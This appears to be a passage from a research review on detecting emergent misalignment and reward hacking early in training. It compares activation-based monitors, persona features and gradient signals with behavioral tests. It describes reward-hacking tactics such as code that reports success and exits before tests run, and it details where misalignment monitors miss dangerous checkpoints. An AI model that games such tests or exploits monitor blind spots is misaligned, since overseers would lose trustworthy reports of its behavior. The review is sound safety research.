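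The most thorough attempt to track emergent misalignment through a model's internal activations is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model five instructions that expressed it and five that contradicted it, each followed by the same 30 questions. They then computed a direction for the trait by subtracting the average activation under the contradicting instructions from the average under the expressing ones.

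Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged its activations at the last token of each prompt, before it had written anything. They then measured how far this average had moved along each of the seven directions since the start of fine-tuning. A regressor estimated the current misalignment rate from these seven measurements. They trained one regressor per model on runs with known misalignment rates and set it to raise an alarm when its estimate passed 6%.

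The test covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three datasets that the regressors had not seen. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of their scored answers were misaligned. The table compares the monitor with regressors that used other inputs.

| Input to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
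| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The only behavioral metric in the comparison is training loss, which is poorly suited to this purpose. It measures how well the model predicts the answers in its training data, so it can fall whether those answers are harmful or harmless. The misaligned-answer margin would have been a stronger baseline because it measures the model's preference on questions outside the training topic. Like the monitor, it would need only forward passes.

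Despite this detection accuracy, the median lead was zero, as described earlier. The method makes this likely because it trains the regressor to predict the rate at the same checkpoint the activations come from. A perfect regressor's estimate would cross 6% exactly when the true rate did. Training it to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps later would test whether the activations also contain information about the future rate.

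Readings are also 10 steps apart, so a lead of six steps could appear as zero. The observed misalignment rate comes from one answer to each of 72 questions. If all the answers can be scored, a checkpoint counts as dangerous once five are misaligned. A model with a true rate of 3% has a 6.5% chance of giving at least five misaligned answers, and one with a true rate of 10% has a 14% chance of giving fewer. Sampling luck can therefore make the onset appear a reading or more too early or too late.

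Lowering the monitor's alarm level to 3% while keeping the danger level at 6% would produce earlier alarms. Applying the same rule to the sampled answers would also produce earlier alarms, so the two methods would again have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

The monitor had a good false-alarm record within the tested conditions. It flagged five checkpoints that were still safe, but all five came from runs that later became dangerous, and it raised no alarm in the 12 runs that stayed safe. However, zero false alarms in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. Those runs were also an easy test, because they all used a dataset of number sequences that was meant to cause misalignment but barely changed the activations.

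A harder test used questions about extreme sports, with reckless answers in one set of training runs and careful answers to the same questions in the other. In LLaMA, training on careful answers moved the seven readings 72% as far as training on reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. Across all the sports runs, the monitor missed six of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged two of 216 safe ones. The seven readings together distinguished the two kinds of training better than the total distance they moved did.

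The monitor's main practical advantage is that each check takes less computation. A behavioral evaluation requires 72 written answers of up to 600 tokens, with two judge calls for each, while the monitor requires 115 forward passes and no generated text. However, calibrating it for one model took 12 labeled runs with 13 checkpoints each, or more than 11,000 judged answers. The monitor therefore reduces the total number of judged answers only after it has replaced behavioral evaluation in about 12 further runs.

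That calibration also doesn't always carry over. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, a regressor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, but recalibrating on the larger model's runs reduced the misses to 16%. If a model was already misaligned when fine-tuning began, the alarm never fired. The monitor also missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration runs included no harmful-advice or extreme-sports data.

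### A persona feature that rises at low doses

The best-known case for internal signals appearing before behavioral ones comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Their set had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.

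They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that seemed most relevant. They then steered the model along the direction of each of these. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly, raising it in the original model when added and lowering it in misaligned models when subtracted. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules, so they called it the toxic persona feature.

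The researchers tested how much bad data causes misalignment by training separate models on 6,000 examples each, with different shares of bad answers. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

This lead is in dose rather than time. The model trained on 5% bad data still scored zero on the misalignment test after training had finished. If an alarm is meant to predict whether that run will become misaligned on this test, the rise in the feature was a false alarm. The rise is a useful warning if the developer plans to continue with worse data, or if the model has a weak tendency toward misalignment that the test missed.

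The second possibility is plausible because the behavioral score was coarse. It used 44 prompts and a grader with a strict cutoff. If each prompt received one answer, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6%. Ten independent answers per prompt would lower that limit to about 0.7%, but the score could still miss a small increase. The published comparison between the feature and misalignment doesn't include the log-probability of misaligned answers, so we can't tell from it whether the outputs had also begun to change at 5% bad data.

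Wang and colleagues also relied on hindsight: they ranked the features by how much they increased in nine models that were already misaligned, then used the top-ranked feature to examine the mixtures. They partly addressed this by ranking features on the fine-tuning examples instead of the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. A person would then have to read what each of the 100 features responds to and decide which ones are worrying, and they did not test whether anyone could do this without a known misbehavior to steer toward.

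Later work makes it more likely that such features contribute to misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four openly released models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reduces the hindsight problem by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists. Both results concern causes, but a cause can act at the same time as its effect, so neither shows that the internal change comes before the behavioral one.

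Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by rewarding them for incorrect advice. Some of these models began to mention playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their reasoning. These mentions are another possible warning sign, and researchers can count them without access to activations. Comparing when the mentions and the toxic persona feature first increased in the same run would show which gives earlier warning.

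### Rotations and gradient peaks

Measurements taken step by step within one training run come closer to testing lead time. Turner and colleagues studied such runs in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, built from two thin matrices. At the lowest rank, each matrix is a single vector, so its changes during training are easy to follow. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes their finding as a sudden transition in which the model learns the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of steps.

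Rao and colleagues describe how Turner and colleagues measure a turn in the vector's path. At each step, they take the directions from the vector's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. A straight path gives −1, a right-angle turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. Because the calculation needs the later position, each reading is available five steps late, which reduces any lead the measure might have.

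Turner and colleagues also reported a spike in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch studied how such a transition relates to behavior. They used order parameters, a physics term for quantities that change value when a material changes phase. Their order parameters are behavioral metrics, plain-English descriptions of behavior, such as how aligned a response is, that a language model scores. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Arnold and Lörch found that behavior changed well after the gradient norm peaked.

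The gradient norm is an internal measure, but the training loss may contain much of the same information. In ordinary gradient descent, one small step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the square of the gradient norm, so at a constant learning rate the norm peaks when the loss is falling fastest. Fine-tuning usually uses methods that rescale the gradient, which makes the match only approximate, but a fair test would still check whether the slope of the loss curve provides the same warning. A peak in the gradient norm is also hard to recognize until the norm has begun to fall.

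It is also unclear whether the delay reflects two separate changes or a slow behavioral metric. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* proposes that the behavioral transition follows the peak after a predictable delay. It also describes a result that would contradict this account by showing that the peak is the transition itself. Tracking the misaligned-answer margin at every step would help, because a jump at the peak would mean the outputs had changed before the judged answers did.

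Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the internal signals and found them unreliable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the phases in the opposite order. Some runs used a single rank-one addition to the weights, and others used larger additions throughout the network.

In the larger setup, the gradient norm had no clear spike except one near step 200, which Rao and colleagues considered spurious. The rotation measure in the single-vector setup also jumped near step 200 during the first phase, but this did not match a change in the misalignment rate. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. An alarm based on those peaks would have fired often, with little connection to the model's behavior.

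This result weakens the case for the two signals, but the comparison for the rotation measure is flawed. Rao and colleagues compared the jump in the single-vector setup with misalignment rates from the larger setup. The two kinds of run could change at different times, so a mismatch between them is weak evidence about whether the signal works within one run. The experiments also use only one base model and mostly one dataset.

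*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* criticizes one argument based on the similarity of successive LoRA checkpoints as correlational and reported without a null, a measurement of the similarity expected by chance. This objection applies more generally to claims both for and against the signal. To interpret a spike, researchers need to know how often one appears in harmless fine-tuning.

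In the behavioral part of the experiment, about 40 safe examples at first seemed enough to reverse the misalignment, and further risky training did not bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Without this control, an internal measure compared with the original behavior curve could have appeared to track lasting alignment when it was tracking the length of the training answers.

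### The same models measured inside and out

Kaplan compared activations and answers more directly, fine-tuning two models on medical advice: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. Each training set had 6,000 examples. The share with subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all, and the rest were correct. Like the OpenAI experiment, this one compares finished models trained on different shares of bad answers, so it can't show how many training steps earlier an internal warning would appear.

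The main behavioral test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task required. A separate language model classified the answers. For the internal measure, Kaplan used the public code of Nghiem and colleagues to measure how far the activations had moved toward power-seeking. The table gives the change in each of Qwen's measures as a percentage of the difference between training on only correct advice and training on only harmful advice.

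| Harmful share of data | Power-seeking, internal | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | Self-interest, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 15% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% | 46% | 7% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% | 78% | 10% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 94% | 72% |

At 75% harmful data, the model would have passed the usual behavioral test. With reasoning on, its self-interest score was within about one percentage point of the score after training on correct advice alone. The internal reading had already made 71% of its full shift. With reasoning off, however, the share of aligned answers had fallen by 30 percentage points, also 71% of its full shift. Turning reasoning off revealed the problem as clearly as reading the activations did, much as exaggerated prompts matched the internal intervention in the image generator.

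The reasoning setting explains much of the apparent disagreement between activations and answers. Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, so they are best compared with behavior with reasoning off. The reassuring test result at 75% was accurate for users who always leave reasoning on, but it gave no warning to those who may shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

Even brief reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with 75% harmful data, aligned answers fell by 21 points without reasoning but by only 5 points after 256 tokens of it. The model did not appear to be using the reasoning to conceal bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which used examples without reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets earlier safety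 training take effect.

At lower doses of harmful data, the internal reading may have been slightly ahead. At 50% harmful data, it had completed 49% of its full shift, compared with 35% for self-interest answers with reasoning off. But the power-seeking readings from two training runs that differed only in random seed were 16% of the full shift apart, so the gap could be noise. Harmful medical answers had completed 46% of their shift at the same dose, though they measure the task the model was trained on rather than the spread of misalignment to other behavior.

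In Llama, the internal reading and behavior moved in the same direction, but perhaps not at the same rate. Kaplan describes both as near their full shift at 75% harmful data. In the published figures, the internal reading had made 94% of its full shift by then, and behavior had made 61%. The behavior figure comes from the share of aligned self-interest answers, which had fallen by 18.6 of an eventual 30.6 percentage points. A judge that graded the answers from 1 to 7 gave almost the same figure for behavior, 60%. The difference between the internal reading and behavior is worth testing again, but it amounts to about 10 percentage points in the share of aligned answers, close to the smallest change the test could reliably detect in Llama.

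The largest gap in favor of an internal measure is for a different trait, harmlessness. Qwen's internal harmlessness reading had completed 54% of its shift at 25% harmful data and all of it at 75%. On clearly harmful requests with reasoning off, the graded judge's score had completed only 46% of its shift at 75%. The internal measure may really respond at a lower share of harmful data. However, the test had only 35 such requests, harmlessness had the smallest full shift of the seven traits, and picking out the earliest of seven readings afterward is likely to turn up one that looks early by chance.

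The readings also did not reproduce OpenAI's result at very low doses of harmful data. At 7.5%, the power-seeking and honesty readings had not moved measurably. The harmlessness reading had made 23% of its shift, subject to the same reservations. The toxic persona feature may be more sensitive than these broad directions, or GPT-4o may respond differently from a 9-billion-parameter model.

Kaplan does not report log-probabilities of misaligned answers for these models. They would be most useful with reasoning on, where the other behavioral metrics were close to their ceiling. After training on correct advice, 97% of the model's replies already received the graded judge's top score. A log-probability has no such ceiling, but in a reasoning model it depends on the reasoning before the answer. An evaluator would have to sample several chains of reasoning for each question, compute the probabilities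 of the fixed answers after each one, and average them.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to the readings

An internal alarm also should not go off when a developer fine-tunes a model on good data, and single readings do badly on that test. In Qwen, fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful answers, but the model's answers did not become more self-interested. Kaplan concludes that the internal readings are sensitive but not specific.

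Suppose one unit is the amount the reading moves when the training answers switch from correct to harmful. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone then moves the reading about two units from the original model. Training on 25% harmful data would bring it to about 2.2, and training on all harmful data to 3. An alarm set low enough to catch the 25% case would be only 0.2 units above the level reached by harmless training, and two runs with different random seeds can differ by 0.16. A developer could measure that harmless level with a second fine-tune on clean data of the same kind, but that requires knowing which data are clean.

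But some of the internal change during harmless training may reflect a real loss of safety. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct medical advice. Whether the internal change counts as a false alarm therefore depends on the behavior it is supposed to predict. It was a false alarm for self-interest but might have been a correct warning of weaker refusals.

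Long training causes a similar problem. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned their four models for 626 steps on ordinary instructions, and the models remained safe. An alarm based only on movement along the main direction of change flagged about 69% of those checkpoints. When the alarm also used the number of training steps and its calibration included a long harmless run, it flagged none in three models and about 3% in the fourth. It still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. The improvement came partly from knowing how far a model normally drifts by a given step, which is learned from other runs rather than from the monitored model's activations.

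*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking internal and behavioral measures together throughout fine-tuning and comparing them with matched harmless runs. The extreme-sports runs provide most of that design, with the same questions in both conditions and readings every 10 steps, but they lack a continuous behavioral metric. Scoring the 69 answer pairs from Haseeb and Tahir would supply one. It would take 138 forward passes at each checkpoint, slightly more than the monitor's 115, and the harmless runs would show how far the margin rises under harmless fine-tuning.

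## Reward hacking: estimating a behavior too rare to observe

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic test scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. A coding model might submit a program that reports success and quits before any tests run. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that training reinforces this cheating whenever it succeeds.

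A hack can be too rare to show up in a test of a few hundred answers and still shape training. If a model hacks once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of a million attempts will include about ten hacks, and each rewarded hack makes the next more likely. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents sometimes switched abruptly, with little warning, to strategies that did well on a flawed score and badly on the real goal.

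### Importance sampling

In *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI tried to estimate rates of reward hacking too low to measure by sampling. Each coding problem came with two checkers, one with a deliberate flaw and one secure. For example, one flawed checker skipped every test if the code contained a certain comment. A solution counted as a hack if it passed the flawed checker but failed the secure one.

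The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an openly released reasoning model, on solutions that exploited 14 kinds of flaw, then tested its checkpoints on 10 other kinds. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced two hacks. Four kinds of hack did not appear until checkpoint 25.

Importance sampling makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model starts its reasoning with the words *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that some other source writes the same opening. The evaluator draws *n* openings from the other source, has the model continue each one, and calculates

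estimated hack rate = (1/*n*) × sum of *E* × *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) over the *n* attempts,

where *E* is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model starts with a plan to cheat in 1 of every 100,000 attempts, and half of those attempts end in a hack. An evaluator would need about 200,000 ordinary attempts to see one hack. If the other source writes the plan half the time, about 50 of 100 attempts start with it and about 25 end in a hack. Each hack has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.00002/100 = 0.000005, which matches the true rate of 1 in 200,000.

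The method's estimate is right on average, but it can be far off if hacks also happen in another way. Suppose ordinary reasoning leads to a hack once in 1,000 attempts, which makes the true rate about 0.001. The other 50 attempts start with ordinary reasoning and have a weight of about 2 each. There is a 95% chance that none of them ends in a hack, which leaves the estimate at 0.000005, or 200 times too low. If one does, the estimate jumps to about 0.02, which is 20 times too high.

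The openings therefore need to lead to hacks and be something the model might plausibly write. EleutherAI took them from a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on examples of the tested kinds of hacks that contained no reasoning. When this copy reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led toward a hack but stayed close to the original model's style. At the first checkpoint, its five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the model being tested, compared with −28.8 for openings written by Claude and −44.5 for openings from a fine-tuned model of another family.

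The estimate is a behavioral metric, but it requires examples of the hack being monitored and permission to fine-tune a copy of the model.

### A poor estimate with a useful trend

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Sampled hack rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
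| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |

Over the first three checkpoints in the table, the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. They typically depended on one to ten successful hacks with very uneven weights, which helps explain why the estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the sampled rate rose. The estimate at checkpoint 76 is not a valid probability. An evaluator could not use these numbers to certify that a training run is safe.

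The trend was more useful. EleutherAI measured how fast each metric rose over the first two or three checkpoints and used that slope to predict which types of hack would later exceed 10% of attempts. The table gives the AUROC of each prediction.

| Metric tracked | Two checkpoints | Three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate, openings from a copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Estimated rate, openings from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
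| Estimated rate, openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example hacks | 0.50 | 0.45 |

These results come from only 16 cases. The six positive cases were hacks that the exploit-trained model later used often. Of the ten negative cases, two came from the same model and eight from controls trained on unrelated data. A metric that only distinguished the exploit-trained model from the controls would rank 48 of the 60 positive–negative pairs correctly, and guessing on the other 12 would give it an expected AUROC of 0.90. The perfect score at three checkpoints also required ranking the exploit-trained model's two negative cases below all six positive ones, which would happen by chance one time in 28.

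EleutherAI acknowledges that its controls were too easy to tell apart from models that learn to hack. In a real training run, both kinds of model may have trained on the same data. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the researchers had wanted to use reinforcement learning, but the Qwen 3 models they tried learned to hack very slowly unless prompted to look for hacks. They switched to supervised fine-tuning, so the model never had to discover a hack for itself.

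Ordinary sampling might also have given a warning. The overall sampled rate rose from 0.03% to 0.45% over the first three checkpoints, but the published AUROC comparison doesn't include that rate's slope. The estimate is more useful for the four kinds of hack that didn't appear in samples until checkpoint 25. For these, it had reached 0.00007 by checkpoint 6 but was about 800 times lower at checkpoint 15, so someone watching live would have had trouble telling the early rise from noise.

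### Why the log-probability of a hack failed

The log-probability of an example hack is a continuous metric, yet it predicted no better than chance and did not even distinguish the exploit-trained model from the controls. Replacing a thresholded metric with a continuous one is therefore not enough, because the result also depends on which output the evaluator scores.

EleutherAI scored each example hack immediately after the problem, with no reasoning in between. GPT-OSS normally reasons before it writes code, so these scores measure how probable a hack is in a situation that rarely occurs. The controls may also have distorted the comparison, because training on ordinary code can make any properly formatted program more probable, including a hack, just as learning the format of a multiple-choice test makes every option more probable. EleutherAI could have reduced this effect by subtracting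 the log-probability of an honest solution to the same problem, and addressed the missing reasoning by scoring both solutions after several samples of the model's own reasoning.

Another difficulty seems to be that most early hacks followed innocent-looking reasoning, which would also explain why importance sampling underestimated their rate. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". These words were absent from three of four cases at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. The hacks looked accidental at first and increasingly deliberate at later checkpoints.

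Openings that steer toward a hack from the first words mostly measure deliberate hacking, so they miss the accidental hacks that made up most of the early rate. The trend could still be predictive if most hacking later becomes deliberate. It would be less predictive of hacks that remain accidental, such as code that passes because the tests cover too few cases. EleutherAI excluded two such types from its main analysis.

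### Internal monitors that judge finished answers

EleutherAI's comparison included no internal measure. Other researchers have used activations and gradients to detect reward hacking, but mostly to classify answers a model has already written.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned versions of three models on ordinary instructions, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. They trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of versions trained only on hacking from those of versions trained only on ordinary instructions, then applied it to the mixed versions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

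Wilhelm and colleagues report that the signal often appears early within a response. In Llama, it was strongest near the start of the reasoning, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. They did not follow a model through training, so their results don't measure lead time in training steps. They also used GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers as ground truth, so this test could not show that activations reveal hacks a reader of the output would miss.

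Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, used gradients instead. For each answer, they calculated how a small set of added weights would have to change to make the model's reasoning more probable. They compressed these gradients into short vectors and sorted them into two clusters. They then used a language model, in place of a human expert, to judge which cluster contained the hacks from 16 answers in each.

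This method, called GRIFT, comes closer to early detection because the researchers tested it on successive checkpoints. On math problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, it detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints tested, before hacking became dominant at step 20. Two monitors based on the model's text reached F1 scores of at most 0.53 and 0.43 in those steps. But some answers at these checkpoints were already hacks, and GRIFT needs enough hacks to form a cluster. It can therefore find hacks that look honest, but it can't warn of hacking before it starts.

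A behavioral test, which needs only the model's outputs, can also expose these hacks when the evaluator knows the loophole. Wang and colleagues decided which math and code answers were hacks by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model still got the problem right. The gradients are more useful when nobody knows the loophole.

### Activations compared with direct questions

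In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured the lead time of warnings from both activations and answers during reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems whose tests had three known flaws. A solution counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of the complete ones. From about step 164, the hack rate stayed above 25%.

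At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how to pass the tests without solving the task. Two other language models graded the replies. The internal measure came from the model's activations at the end of each question, before it replied.

| Ability | Onset in activations | Onset in replies |
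|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | step 22 | step 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | step 43 | step 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | step 96 | step 103 |

The model's activations changed 68 to 142 steps before sustained hacking, and its replies changed 61 to 137 steps before. Asking the model therefore gave at least 90% of the lead time without requiring access to its activations. The result was similar for the image generator, where exaggerated prompts worked about as early as the internal intervention.

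Even the remaining lead of four to seven steps is uncertain. The activations and the graded replies have different scales, so a small change in either threshold could change which one crosses first. Beigi and colleagues also derived the activation measure from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken hold, so nobody could have used it during the run. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted directions for three concepts before reinforcement learning and found them almost unchanged afterward, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. A developer might therefore be able to avoid this problem by fixing such a direction before training. But that paper used its scores to separate hacking attempts from honest ones and did not measure lead time.

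The replies also gave information about later hacking that the current hack rate didn't. Beigi and colleagues calculated how often the model showed all three abilities when asked about known hacks. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those that scored high on this measure averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that scored low. However, the score rises during training and the comparison didn't control for training step, so some of the difference may arise because high-scoring checkpoints came later.

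False alarms are harder to judge, because the score was a poor guide to current behavior but a good warning of what would happen if the flawed tests returned. When the researchers switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed at about 73%. An alarm based on the score would have kept sounding even though the model had almost stopped hacking. Yet when they restored the flawed tests, the hack rate climbed back to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

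### Forecasts and warnings from training statistics

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts hacking before a training run starts, using only behavior. Its simulator gives each training problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It learns from a few completed runs how successes and failures change these probabilities, then simulates a new run. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when half of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts would be hacks. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a prediction from five real runs with the same settings.

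Deng and colleagues also found that a model with a higher initial hack rate could take longer to reach the point where half of all attempts are hacks. Even a perfect importance-sampling estimate of the current rate would therefore not be enough to predict when a model will reach it. But the simulator only works for hacks that a detector can already recognize, and ordinary sampling would reveal the problem long before half of all attempts were hacks. This makes the simulator more useful for choosing safer training settings than for discovering a new hack.

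Barez and colleagues describe a forecast by Abahana and colleagues (2026) that combines several training diagnostics, including the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model has drifted, and the diversity of its outputs. It predicted reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. A developer can't tell from that figure alone how many steps of warning to expect or how much any internal diagnostic contributed.

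A behavioral metric as simple as a count of the model's actions may warn of training collapse, a related failure. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four runs of an agent that answers questions by searching and reading. The number of steps the agent took per episode jumped about 15 training steps before its reward fell. Verma recommends treating 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, but calibrated that threshold on the same runs and gives no false-alarm rate. These runs also lost reward, whereas a model that hacks successfully keeps its reward high.

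The count doesn't always rise before a collapse. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a coding agent's count fell from 9 to 1 between training steps 17 and 25, while the reward dropped to a tenth of its earlier value. An alarm set to detect a jump would have missed that decline.

*RAGEN* (2025) found another behavioral warning in the spread of rewards across attempts. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In a box-pushing game, both fell together near step 10. By the time the gradient norm, an internal measure, spiked, the collapse was already irreversible.
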